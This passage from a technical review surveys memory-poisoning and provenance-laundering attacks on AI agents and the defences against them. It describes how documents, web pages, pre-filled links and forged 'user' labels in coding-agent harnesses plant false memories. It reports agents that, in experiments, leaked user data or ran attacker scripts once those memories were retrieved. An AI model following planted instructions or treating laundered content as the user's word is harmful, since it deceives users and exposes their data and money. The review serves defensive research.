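Dash and colleagues also ran four existing prompt-injection defences on the attack texts and on 2,997 harmless examples. PIGuard and CommandSans use small classifiers, while DataFilter uses a language model with 8 billion parameters and PromptArmor uses one with 70 billion. The table shows the percentage of attacks each defence detected and the percentage of harmless examples it wrongly flagged.

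| Defence | Attacks with a pattern | Attacks without one | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7 | 18.3 | 0.3 |
| DataFilter | 28.9 | 10.7 | 53.3 |
| CommandSans | 68.3 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| PromptArmor | 84.4 | 42.5 | 1.0 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.3 | 46.7 | 5.3 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.8 | 43.3 | 8.7 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.5 | 42.3 | 2.7 |

All four detectors caught far fewer of the attacks without a pattern. They look for instructions to the model, and a false fact doesn't contain any. Retraining the two classifiers on memory attacks helped them catch more of these, but no version caught even half. Adapting PromptArmor made it slightly worse overall.

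More training data may not solve this, because a harmful sentence can have the same wording as a harmless one. Either a real supplier or a fraudster could write "Please use our new account for future payments." Telling them apart requires information about who sent the document and what the agent may do with its contents. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend checks when the agent writes a memory, rather than more input filtering.

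### Sleeper memory poisoning

Pulipaka and colleagues assume the same limited access but test stronger models, with an attack they optimised in advance. They call it sleeper memory poisoning because the false memory can stay dormant until a relevant request arrives.

The injection test has 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory to plant. The documents come from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, code and patents. In 500 pairs, the false memory is meant to change how the assistant talks to the user, for example by inventing a brand preference, a political belief or a health condition. In the other 200, it is meant to make an agent do something, such as send files to an outside address. The attack uses one template that works with any document and any false memory. To find the template, one language model proposed candidates and another explained why the unsuccessful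 ones had failed.

The next table gives the percentage of pairs in which the assistant stored the false memory. "Tool" means the assistant wrote its own memories, and "manager" means a separate model wrote them. "Whole chain" is the percentage of attempts in which the system stored the memory, then retrieved it and acted on it in a later session on a related topic.

| Model | Behaviour: tool | Behaviour: manager | Behaviour: whole chain | Action: tool | Action: manager | Action: whole chain |
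|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 41.0 | 97.0 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 58.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 | 65.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 52.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | not reported | 88.5 | 82.5 | not reported |

The whole-chain figures come from a separate calculation with its own injection rates, some of them lower than those in the table. For GPT-5.5 and behaviour goals, it goes as follows. Out of 100 documents, all 100 planted their false memory. The retrieval step then found 95 of these memories when the user asked about a related topic, and the model acted on 61.1% of the memories it received:

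1.000 × 0.950 × 0.611 = 0.580

The attack therefore worked 58 times out of 100. When the later request had nothing to do with the memory, the retrieval step found only 5%, and the model acted on none of them:

1.000 × 0.050 × 0.000 = 0

The injection rate was 100% in both cases, so on its own it says little about the harm.

Across the five models in this calculation, the whole chain worked in 41.0% to 73.9% of attempts for behaviour goals and in 3.0% to 66.0% for action goals. Both ranges assume a related request. With an unrelated request, the highest rate was 5%.

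The paper describes another figure from the study, 60–89%, inconsistently. In the introduction, it is the rate at which assistants retrieve the planted memories, but in the abstract, it is the rate at which agents carry out the attacker's action after retrieving the memory. The results tables support the abstract, with retrieval rates of 94–98% and usage rates of 60–89% for action goals and related requests.

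### Why do the models differ so much?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored far fewer false memories than the other models, especially those meant to trigger an action. It often recognised the attack and told the user about it. In the behaviour tests with its own memory tool, 42% of the cases where it wrote nothing were open refusals, compared with at most 4% for any other model. In such cases, the other models usually ignored the planted text without comment, so their users would not learn that a document contained text meant to change the assistant's memory.

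For behaviour goals, Sonnet stored fewer of the false memories than GPT-5.4 but acted on 82.5% of those it retrieved, against 45.6% for GPT-5.4. As a result, the whole chain worked more often on Sonnet (52%) than on GPT-5.4 (41%). For action goals, Sonnet's whole-chain rate of 3% is based on only three successful attacks.

The injection rate also depends on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored nearly all the false claims in a setup that imitates ChatGPT, but fewer in setups modelled on Claude and Gemini, which present documents and memory tools differently. Rates were mostly lower when a separate model managed memory, because the assistant then has to repeat the false claim in its reply and the manager has to decide to store it. Swapping only the manager model changed the injection rate by a factor of 2.6.

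How often a false memory reaches the model depends on the retrieval method. In the tests behind the whole-chain figures, a separate model picked the relevant memories and rarely picked a false one for an unrelated request. When Pulipaka and colleagues instead retrieved the five entries closest by embedding, from a pool of 40 to 60, the false memories about actions came up for 98–99% of unrelated requests. Embedding search returns its five best matches even when none of them is relevant. The models still ignored most of these memories, but each retrieval was another chance for a false memory to affect what they did.

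Legitimate memories in the store made little difference to most models' injection rates. This is consistent with the re-test of MINJA, because MINJA depends on its records being more similar to the next query than the legitimate records are, whereas a document can plant its memory in a single session whatever else the store contains.

Pulipaka and colleagues also took attacks that had worked in their main experiment and tried them on the public web versions of the assistants. They planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts each on ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, these figures don't estimate how often an attack succeeds, but they do show that the attack works on real products as well as in a simulation.

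### Can a better system prompt stop it?

Pulipaka and colleagues first tried telling the agent not to save anything from a document unless the user confirmed it. GPT-5.5 still stored 94.6% of the false behaviour memories. A longer instruction, which an automated search had refined against earlier attacks, cut this to 1.2%. When the researchers then optimised the attack against the prompt containing this longer instruction, the rate rose to 15.2%. On Kimi K2.6, the same step raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%.

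Marking documents as untrusted had equally uneven effects. With the marks and a strict reminder, GPT-5.5 stored 4.6% of the false behaviour memories, but GPT-5.4 stored 69.6%. A developer would therefore have to retest each defence for every model, and against attackers who know about it. Scanning documents before the assistant reads them looks more promising, since the best scanner located the planted text with a score above 0.96. But this attack relies on a recognisable template, and the score doesn't measure how well the scanner finds a plain false statement like the one in the supplier's PDF.

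### Does a stored instruction lead to an action?

Leong (2026) argues in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* that storing a malicious instruction and acting on it are separate safety properties, and that a test should score each. In the experiment, a company's document collection contains a fake compliance memo that tells staff to forward outgoing emails to an outside auditor, whose address belongs to the attacker. In the first session, the user asks the agent to look up compliance rules and save them. In the fourth session, after two unrelated ones, the user asks the agent to draft a project update. The attack succeeds if the agent emails the attacker.

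Leong ran this test on 29 model endpoints from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, usually ten times each. Seven endpoints sent the email in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not store the instruction. GPT-5 sent the email in one run out of ten and GPT-5.1 in all ten, so newer models were not always safer.

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the instruction but leaked nothing in 40 runs each. They hardly sent any emails in those runs, because the user had only asked for a draft. In a follow-up, Leong supplied the text and asked the agent to send it. GPT-5.4 then leaked the email in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 and Haiku in 6. The instruction had been harmless in the first test only because the user never asked the agent to send anything. Similarly, an assistant with a stored instruction about payments could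 seem safe for months if it is only asked to summarise invoices.

In a second experiment, Leong tested six defences on nine open-weight models chosen because they were vulnerable. Filters on the user's message failed because the attack was in a document. Small filters on retrieved documents checked the memo but let it through, although three frontier models flagged it as malicious in a separate test. The only defence that worked was removing the tool that reads memories back, which stopped the attack on eight of the nine models but also takes away much of the point of having a memory. Even then, some models in a further test retrieved the memo from the document collection again and followed it in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. Cleaning a memory store may therefore achieve little while the agent can still reach the original document.

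The setup favours the attacker. Two of the three documents in the collection are malicious, the user asks the agent to save what it finds, and the tools are simulated. The figures are therefore better suited to comparing models and defences than to predicting how often real agents leak data. They come from a corrected version of the paper, which replaced earlier results for frontier models that a software bug had distorted.

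### What has happened in real products?

Companies already use a simple form of memory poisoning for marketing. *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit* (Microsoft, February 2026) describes links, often behind a "Summarize with AI" button, that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 such prompts in links sent by email, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. Some accounts wrongly give the number of companies as 50.

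Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many assistants stored the instruction or gave different recommendations afterwards. It notes that the effect varied between products and over time. The method needs little skill, since free software packages and website plugins generate the buttons.

Unlike text planted in a document, the prompt in these links appears in the user's own input field, so the assistant receives it as a request from the user. Even a system that carefully separated the user's words from outside content would treat it as trusted. Microsoft says that Copilot now filters known injection patterns, separates instructions from external content and lets users view and delete memories, and that several of the reported behaviours no longer work there.

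Security researchers have shown more harmful attacks on products. In September 2024, Johann Rehberger demonstrated that a web page could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made its macOS app send the user's later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI stopped the app from sending the data out this way, but web pages could still write false memories. In February 2025, Rehberger planted a false memory in Google's Gemini using a document with an instruction that took effect at the user's next ordinary reply, much like MPBench's conditional commands. Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low. Gemini notifies users when it saves a memory, so an attentive user can delete a false one.

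In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked a travel assistant it had built on Amazon Bedrock. A malicious web page inserted an instruction into the summary the agent wrote at the end of the session, and in later sessions the agent leaked the user's booking details. Unit 42 attributed this to a general weakness of language models, not a flaw in Bedrock. The remedy was to turn on protections Amazon already offered, such as its filter for prompt attacks.

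In 2026, researchers at Cisco used a malicious software package to overwrite the memory files of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The package ran its own code on the developer's computer, so the attack didn't depend on the model saving anything. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, where they had particular influence on the model. This limits the effect of a false memory but doesn't prevent malicious code from changing the file.

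None of these cases is a known theft. Microsoft attributes every prompt it found to a real business rather than to hackers or scammers, which fits the view that criminals still rarely poison agent memories. They may have little reason to while they can send fake invoices directly to people. But Microsoft searched for links with words such as "remember" in a pre-filled prompt, and that search would miss a false account number in a PDF. A company that lost money this way might also classify the loss as ordinary invoice fraud, particularly if its assistant's memory did not include the source of the account number.

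## How does rewriting hide where a memory came from?

The supplier's PDF shows that an outsider provided the new bank account. The stored entry, "User pays this supplier at the new account", makes it look as if the office worker provided it. This is provenance laundering, where rewriting keeps a claim but makes it appear to come from a more trusted source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a failure of authority, because outside content that should justify very little seems to have the user's backing once it is rewritten.

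In the supplier case, two rewrites hide the memory's source. The summary presents the PDF's request as a message from the assistant. The extraction model, which looks for facts about the user, then records that message as something the user does.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, gives a formal version. Let a defence D assign each memory x a level of authority, in the order untrusted < agent < trusted. The defence is open to laundering if an attacker can bring about some rewriting τ, without genuine approval from the user or a trusted source, such that

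D(τ(x)) > D(x).

Here x is the sentence in the PDF and τ is summarization followed by extraction. A defence that treats documents as untrusted but the user's habits as trusted would move the claim from the lowest trust level to the highest.

### Three routes to a more trusted source

The supplier's claim takes the first route Louck describes, the agent's own summary. When an agent summarizes a document, the result looks like the agent's own note and can lose its link to the document. The summary also tends to lose any suspicious phrasing. A content filter, which evaluates a memory by its text, then has only an ordinary sentence about a payment to check.

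A trusted tool can also repeat untrusted content. Suppose the fraudster enters the new account number in an online form for suppliers, and the company's accounting software saves it. When the assistant looks up the supplier, it gets the number from the accounting software, so the number reaches the filter as a normal database result. A record naming the software as the source would be correct, but it would identify the last system that handled the number, not the person who supplied it.

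Finally, several planted items can look like independent agreement. The fraudster could send the PDF, repeat the account number in an email and put it on a fake supplier website. Each item might keep its correct source, but the agent has no record that one person wrote all three. A filter that checks each item separately finds nothing wrong, and a system that counts agreeing sources will rate the claim as more reliable with each copy.

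Louck tested these routes on eight models, with actions such as payments and settings changes. Without a defence, laundered memories led to the attacker's action in 68% of runs. A defence that scored the content of memories stopped every direct attack but left the rate for laundered memories at 68%. A defence that followed the links between memories and their sources also stopped every direct attack, and it cut the rate for laundered memories to 47%. It caught the planted agreement, where the links were intact, but failed against summaries and trusted tools.

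In a smaller test, Louck varied how suspicious a memory had to look before a language model blocked it. The strictest setting stopped all laundered attacks but also blocked every legitimate action. The best setting that allowed every legitimate action let 25.9% of the attacks succeed. A stricter rule for links rejected any memory of unclear origin. This stopped attacks that went through summaries, but it also blocked every legitimate action that relied on such a memory. Attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time, because the link to the tool was genuine.

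Louck built these versions of the defences to compare them with a new design. The content-scoring version accepts any value that two items agree on, so its failure against planted agreement follows from its rule. The results are therefore better evidence of what each type of defence can't detect than of how often laundering happens.

### How often does a summary launder its source?

Xu and colleagues measured this with pairs of tasks. In the first task, an agent reads outside content and a model condenses it into a memory. In the second, the agent retrieves the memory and may take a high-risk action that the user has not authorised. Six small open-weight models wrote the memories. They were told to write helpful memories but not told to track sources. The study used 96 attacks based on AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, and 30 attacks written for the study.

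The laundering rate is the share of attacks in which the memory presents outside content as the user's history, as part of an established workflow, or as something like a confirmation. Xu and colleagues do not explain whether people, a model or a fixed rule classified the memories, so a lenient criterion could have raised the laundering rates. Attack success is the share of attacks in which the agent carried out the unauthorised action. The table gives both as percentages.

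| Model that wrote the memory | AgentDojo: laundered | AgentDojo: attack succeeded | Written for the study: laundered | Written for the study: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 95.8 | 5.2 | 86.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.0 | 8.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 10.4 | 100 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 49.0 | 100 | 93.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 12.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.9 | 5.2 | 90.0 | 80.0 |

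On AgentDojo, almost every memory hid its source, yet most attacks failed. The summaries may have dropped details that the attacker's action depends on, such as an address, an account or a file name. These attacks succeeded most often with the largest Qwen model, possibly because it kept more of those details, but the study does not test this.

The supplier entry has the same gap. It contains no account number, so it can't redirect a payment by itself. But if the agent reopens the PDF to find the number, the entry gives it a reason to use that number. Xu and colleagues similarly warn that a low attack success rate does not make a laundered memory safe.

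Keeping the original text does not stop the attack either. In the runs with Mistral, raw storage produced no laundering, but every attack succeeded. Raw storage does preserve evidence of where the content came from, which a defence could use.

After the rewriting, the memories contained little that a filter could detect. A filter that searched for common injection phrases blocked none of the attacks that used summarised memories. A broader filter, which also looked for terms such as payments and passwords, cut attack success for Qwen2.5 14B from 93% to 20% on the attacks written for the study. However, it also blocked half of the legitimate actions, and it made no difference on a further set of attacks with more indirect wording. All six models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current frontier models.

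### How can compaction turn a web page into the user's voice?

In those experiments, a model lost the record of the source while writing a summary. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026), who works at the software security company Pixee, found that ordinary software in coding agents can erase that record before the model starts writing.

The software around a coding agent's model, called a harness, stores every message with a role, such as "user" or "tool". Before compaction, some harnesses join all the messages into one long text and mark each message's role with a plain text label. They don't change identical labels inside the messages, so an attacker can put a user label in a web page and make the next line look as if the user had typed it. The summarising model is supposed to record the user's instructions, so it records this line as one of them.

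Dabirsiaghi tested nine harnesses by planting a forged line in tool output that made it seem the user had approved a setup script in advance. Three frontier models each summarised the conversation five times, using each harness's own compaction prompt. A language model judged whether each summary attributed the approval to the user, and a model from another family agreed with it on all 18 cases checked.

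| Harness | How it passes messages to the summariser | Summaries that laundered the approval |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | One text with plain labels | 15 of 15 each |
| OpenHands | One text with plain labels | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | One text with plain labels | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Separate messages with roles | 0 of 15 each |

When the forged line was absent, no summary contained a laundered approval. In the harnesses that kept roles separate, summaries often included the attacker's words but presented them as the contents of a document. Summarising can preserve provenance if the software has preserved it up to that point.

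In a separate control on pi, the planted text was laundered in 87% of runs with a forged user label and in 6% without one. In another experiment on pi, the rates were 67–69% with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhipu. The similar rates support the view that the harness is the cause, though Dabirsiaghi does not explain why they are lower than the 100% in the table. These lower rates may combine results for texts with and without the label.

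### Did the laundered approval change what agents did?

In one test, Dabirsiaghi planted a rule against touching a directory, then gave the summary to a new agent whose task required editing a file there. The agent's plan avoided the file in 92% of runs with the planted rule, 98% with a genuine rule from the user, and 6% with no rule. The test measured written plans, and some runs used simplified versions of the harnesses.

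Other agents could run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment. On pi, the agent ran the attacker's script in all five runs when the context was about 26,000 tokens, but in two of five when it was about 263,000 tokens. The forged approval appeared in the summary every time. A genuine approval from the user produced the same results as the forged one at each size, so the agent had not become better at spotting the forgery. It was more cautious about the script when the approval was one line in a detailed summary.

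The most realistic test used the complete pi program with a scripted user. The agent fetched a setup guide, inspected the script it recommended, and declined to run it. The user then triggered compaction and asked the agent to continue. With the forged line in the guide, the agent ran the script in three of six sessions. Without the line, it did so in none of five. (A sixth session without the line did not count, because the agent had already run the script before compaction.)

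In one of the successful attacks, the summary preserved the agent's security concerns but added that the user had approved the script. The agent ran it two seconds after the user asked what came next. The paper is inconsistent about the other successes. According to one passage, all three summaries contained the forged approval, but another passage describes a success without any explicit approval from the user.

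In the live tests, agents never ran a script that would have stolen credentials, even when the false approval was in memory. When the conversation already contained a thorough security review, forged text led to execution in only one of 40 runs. Every run that led to execution used OpenAI models, and most conditions had only three to six runs.

Harness developers can block forged labels by altering any that appear in outside content before adding that content to the messages. Instructions to the summariser work less well. When Dabirsiaghi added Gemini CLI's rule against prompt injection to a setup with plain labels, laundering still occurred in 46% to 62% of runs, depending on the model. A check in code worked better. It compared the claims that a summary attributed to the user with the user's actual messages, and caught 77% of laundered claims while wrongly downgrading 2% of legitimate ones.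 Nobody has yet tested this check against an attacker who tries to evade it.

### When hearsay becomes a settled fact

Rewriting can also remove the doubt from a statement. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) studies what happens when an agent relies on a memory rewritten this way. In the main experiment, an agent decides on requests for access to files. A user called Alice has permission only to view files, but the agent's memory describes her as an administrator. Kwon put this false claim into the prompt in different wordings and counted how often the agent granted access that Alice should not have. The table gives the results as percentages, which cannot exceed 81% because of the mix of requests.

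| How the memory presents the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Attributed to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Attributed to an official record (forged) | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Reportedly" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 68 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
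| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Apart from Haiku, the models treated a claim from an unnamed user almost exactly like a plain statement or an official record. Their decisions changed with how certain the claim sounded, although "reportedly" had little effect. In a second task, where the agent approved expenses from an inflated budget, all five models made the same number of wrong approvals whether the budget figure had no source, a user as its source or a forged official source.

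These wordings went straight into the prompt, so the experiment does not show that memory systems remove doubt. Kwon also gave Mem0 and LangMem, another memory product, five casual remarks about Alice's promotion, and both stored all five as plain facts. But none of the remarks explicitly expressed doubt, so there was little to remove. A test of Zep, which stores memories in a graph, provides better evidence. Zep turned 11 of 12 rumours into plain facts and dropped the named source from all 12 attributed claims, though it kept the original messages alongside the rewritten versions. It did not turn any of the 12 claims with "probably" into a plain fact.

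Changing the extraction prompt can reduce this loss. When Kwon told the extraction model to keep expressions of doubt, wrong decisions based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and agents could still act on confident statements. This change would not stop an attacker who writes a confident lie.

### Why did a warning label help so little?

Kwon also left the confident claim unchanged and added a note that it was unverified, without naming a source. In the access task, the note reduced wrong decisions from 77% to 18% on Sonnet and to 33% on Haiku. Wrong decisions fell only to 71% on Llama and did not fall on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen.

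Kwon's explanation is that a model can ignore a note attached to a confident statement, whereas a tentative statement includes the doubt in the claim itself. This would explain why a similar warning worked so well in the last row of the table. It also means that such warnings are hard to rely on, because small differences in wording can determine whether they have any effect.

In the access task, explicitly telling the agent not to trust the memory stopped the wrong decisions, but the agent then referred every request to someone else, even when the memory was correct. Three models that could also check an official directory made the right decision every time. The directory was always accurate in this test, so the result doesn't show what happens when both sources are wrong. All of Kwon's scenarios were artificial, and some of the models are old. The newer GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5% of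 requests based on hearsay, which suggests that stronger models may detect uncertainty more reliably.

### Is provenance useful if the model only sees it as text?

Writing the source into the memory itself, as in "According to a supplier's PDF, the account has changed", did not reduce the success of attacks when Xu and colleagues tested it. They asked the summarising model to include readable information about the source, with no other protection. On the attacks written for the study, the success rate rose from 87% to 97% with Qwen2.5 3B and stayed at 100% with Llama 3 8B. They also tried inferring a memory's source from its wording. A strict version of this method blocked every legitimate action, and a permissive version let 98% of attacks through.

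A source recorded in a memory's text is unreliable because the next consolidation can drop it, and an attacker can write a false source as easily as a false fact. Even a correct source may not change the model's decision. It is still useful to a person, since a worker who reads "according to a supplier's PDF" may call the supplier before paying.

The coding-agent harnesses that kept roles separate also passed provenance to a model, but the software set the role and a web page could not change it. A memory system could make its origin labels more reliable in the same way, by storing each label in a field outside the entry's text and having the software copy it whenever a model rewrites the entry. If a trusted tool repeats outside content, the label would also have to reflect where the tool's data came from.

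Even a label that no attacker can alter has little effect if the model can ignore it. In both the action gate of Xu and colleagues and the design behind Louck's theorems, the software therefore checks the label before allowing a payment or other risky action.

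## What must be recorded to trace a memory to its source?

Suppose the office worker's company has paid the March invoice to the fraudster's account. An investigator opens the assistant's memory store and finds the entry "User pays this supplier at the new account". The investigator needs to know who said this, about whom, through which channel and when. They also need to know which exact passage the entry came from, which models rewrote it, and whether a model merged it with other entries. They can find this information in the store only if the software saved it when the model wrote the entry.

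*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for tracing what agents do (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), recommends recording a similar list of details for each memory: source type, time, authoring agent, supporting evidence, transformation, confidence and update history. It also recommends that systems distinguish raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revised memories.

The table shows a full record for the supplier entry, with invented IDs and times.

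| Question | Field | Value | Set by |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the entry claim? | Text | "User pays this supplier at the new account" | Model |
| What kind of memory is it? | Kind | Extracted fact | Model |
| Who said it? | Speaker | User | Model |
| About whom? | Subject | User | Model |
| Through which channel? | Origin label | External document, uploaded in the chat | Software |
| When? | Times | PDF 41 uploaded 3 March, 10:12; entry written 10:15 | Software |
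| In which passage? | Source link | Message 2 (assistant's summary), with the quoted sentence | Model picks the quote, software locates it |
| Rewritten by what? | Steps | Assistant wrote message 2 with message 1 and PDF 41 in its context; extraction model wrote entry 207 from message 2 | Software |
| Merged with what? | Parent entries | None | Software |
| How certain is it? | Confidence | 0.9 | Model |

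The fields the model filled in repeat the mistake in the entry's text. They classify an unsupported inference as an extracted fact and list the worker as the speaker. An investigator who had only these fields would conclude that the worker had supplied the account. The fields the software recorded, however, can be used to trace the entry to PDF 41.

### Why the software has to set the origin label

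Wang and colleagues classify provenance links by how they were created. The software that runs the agent logs an "instrumented" link when the event happens. A person or model works out an "inferred" link afterwards. A "declared" link is the agent's own report, such as a citation in its answer. Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest, because a citation can point to a text that doesn't support the claim. An agent's explanation of why it stored something has the same weakness, since the model may have acted on a passage it never mentions.

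The speaker field in the table is a declared link. A model that mistakes a supplier's request for the user's habit will probably also name the user as the speaker, and an attacker who can influence an entry's text can also influence this field. The origin label depends only on how the content arrived, so text in the PDF can't change it as long as the software keeps the label outside the entry's text.

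The label shows that the worker uploaded a document, but not who wrote it. The software can also log everything the model read, but the log doesn't show which parts shaped the result. Wang and colleagues point out that such a log overstates what a step depended on. To establish what it did depend on, someone has to rerun the step with parts of the input removed or use another form of influence tracking.

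A cautious system would therefore link message 2 to both the worker's request and the PDF. In a long session that includes a single web page, such a system would mark every entry after that page as possibly external, leaving the investigator with many entries to check.

### What happens when two entries merge?

Suppose the store also holds entry 130, "User pays this supplier by the 15th", which came from the worker's own message in January. During consolidation, a model combines this entry with the one from the PDF.

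| Field | Entry 130 | Entry 207 | Merged entry 212 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "User pays this supplier by the 15th" | "User pays this supplier at the new account" | "User pays this supplier by the 15th at the new account" |
| Origin label | User's message | External document | User's message and external document |
| Source link | Message 3 of 12 January | Message 2 of 3 March, written with PDF 41 in context | Both links |
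| Steps | Extraction | Summary, extraction | Steps of both entries, then merging |
| Parent entries | None | None | 130 and 207 |

Either origin label would be misleading on its own for entry 212. "User's message" would make the account look as if it came from the worker, while "external document" would cast doubt on a payment date that the worker did give. Keeping both labels would be accurate, but the investigator still couldn't tell from them which half of the sentence came from the PDF.

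Labeling each claim separately solves this. The label on "by the 15th" would link to the worker's message, and the label on "at the new account" would link to the PDF. If the agent later fills in a payment form, the software can look up where the account number came from without treating the payment date as suspect.

Claim-level labels are harder to produce because they require splitting a sentence and assigning each part to a source. If a model does this, it can get the assignment wrong. Some entries can't be split cleanly. A conclusion such as "the March payment will reach the new account by the 15th" depends on both sources, so it needs both labels. Wang and colleagues consider reliable claim-level provenance an open problem for agents that paraphrase, summarise and combine text over many steps. They suggest matching the level of detail to the risk. Links for individual claims may be enough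 for an assistant that only answers questions from documents, but an agent that uses tools needs a record of the source of each value it passes to a tool.

A simpler approach is to merge only entries with the same origin label, or not to merge at all. Mem0's add-only storage would keep entries 130 and 207 apart. The store then grows faster and contains more near-duplicates, but the software never has to work out which part of a sentence came from which source. A system that merges entries can at least keep the parent entries so that someone can undo the merge.

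### TierMem: summaries linked to an unchangeable log

A source link is useful only if the source still exists. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TierMem, a memory system that keeps the full conversation and links every summary to it. They keep the conversation because a summarising model must select what to retain before anyone has asked a question. In their example, the model reduces a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences", so the agent can't later determine whether a snack is safe.

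TierMem writes memories in four steps:

1. The software adds each message to a page of raw log, with its time and speaker.
2. When the page reaches about 1,000 tokens, the software closes it. The page has a permanent ID, and its text does not change again.
3. A model summarises the page into short entries.
4. The software attaches the page's ID to each entry.

Zhu and colleagues built this on Mem0's open-source library, using its optional metadata to hold the page IDs.

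When a user asks a question, TierMem first retrieves summaries. A small trained model, the router, determines whether they contain enough information to answer. If they don't, the agent reads the linked pages and can search the rest of the log in up to three rounds. A model extracts relevant facts from the pages, each with a supporting quote, and the software finds the page that contains the quote. Zhu and colleagues avoid asking the model for page IDs because it could generate false ones. If no page contains the quote, the software uses shared keywords instead, which gives a weaker link. An exact match identifies the page a quote came from, but whether the quote supports the fact must be verified separately.

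TierMem can then write the new facts back to the summary store. If a fact merges with an older entry, the merged entry keeps the page links of both. These links attach to the whole entry, so they have the same limitation as the two labels on entry 212.

The next table compares TierMem with versions that use only summaries or always read raw pages. Accuracy is a percentage, tokens are the average input per question, and time is in seconds. TierMem's token counts include the router's input.

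| Version | LoCoMo: accuracy | Tokens | Time | LongMemEval: accuracy | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5 | 260 | 1.2 | 67.8 | 380 | 5.4 |
| TierMem with router | 85.1 | 3,980 | 6.8 | 75.2 | 4,895 | 10.0 |
| Always raw pages | 87.3 | 7,398 | 17.2 | 80.8 | 7,298 | 13.6 |

On LoCoMo, TierMem is about two percentage points less accurate than always reading the raw pages, and it uses about 46% fewer input tokens. The paper reports a 54.1% reduction, but that figure leaves out the router's input. On LongMemEval, the reduction is about 33% and accuracy drops by 5.6 points. The router identified 71.7% of the LoCoMo questions that needed the raw pages and left the rest to be answered from inadequate summaries.

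Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the links themselves help. Without them, the agent had to search the log by keywords, and accuracy on LoCoMo fell from 85.1% to 83.6%. This is weak evidence for the links, because some of the difference may be chance. Among questions where both versions consulted the raw pages, only the linked version was right on 31 and only the unlinked version on 25. But the linked version also did better, by 16 to 10, among questions where both used only summaries and the links played no part.

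The links are useful to an investigator even if they don't improve the answers, because the investigator can read a page or two instead of searching months of conversation. But TierMem's pages contain dialogue, so unless the application also saves the PDF, an investigator can trace the supplier entry only as far as the assistant's summary.

### Who spoke, and whom is it about?

Zep's graph engine, Graphiti, also links extracted facts to the "episodes", such as messages, that they came from. If a fact no longer names its source, as in Kwon's test, an investigator can follow the link to see who made the claim. A model that receives only the fact can't see this, so the link helps the agent only if the software follows it or passes the source along with the fact.

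A memory's record must also state whom the memory concerns, because a link to a message is not enough to show this. This matters most in group chats, where people often talk about each other. *SPEAKERMEM-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives each memory a "source", the person who provided the information, and an "owner", the person it concerns. If Alice believes that Bob has agreed to something, Alice is the source and Bob is the owner. A system that stored only "Bob has agreed" would present Alice's belief as a decision Bob had made.

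When people talk about themselves, the source and the owner are usually the same. The supplier entry reads this way, as a statement by the worker about the worker. A correct record would list the PDF as the source and the supplier, whose account it gives, as the owner. That would also make the error easier to spot, because no message from the worker mentions paying into the new account.

SpeakerMem-R1 keeps two tracks. The first is a word-for-word copy of every message, made without a language model. For the second, a writing model reads a stretch of conversation, the list of participants and the current memories, then proposes adding an entry, updating one or doing nothing. Ordinary code checks the proposal, including its source and owner, and adds links to the supporting messages. An update creates a new entry and keeps the old one, marked as superseded.

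The update rule can leave a memory with the wrong source, because the new entry takes its source and owner from the old one. If the worker once stated the supplier's old account number and the model later updates that entry with the number from the PDF, the source field would still name the worker. The links to the supporting messages should reveal the change, but only to someone who follows them. Zheng and colleagues designed the system for conversations with reliably identified speakers and did not test it against attackers, so this problem is inferred from the rule rather than observed.

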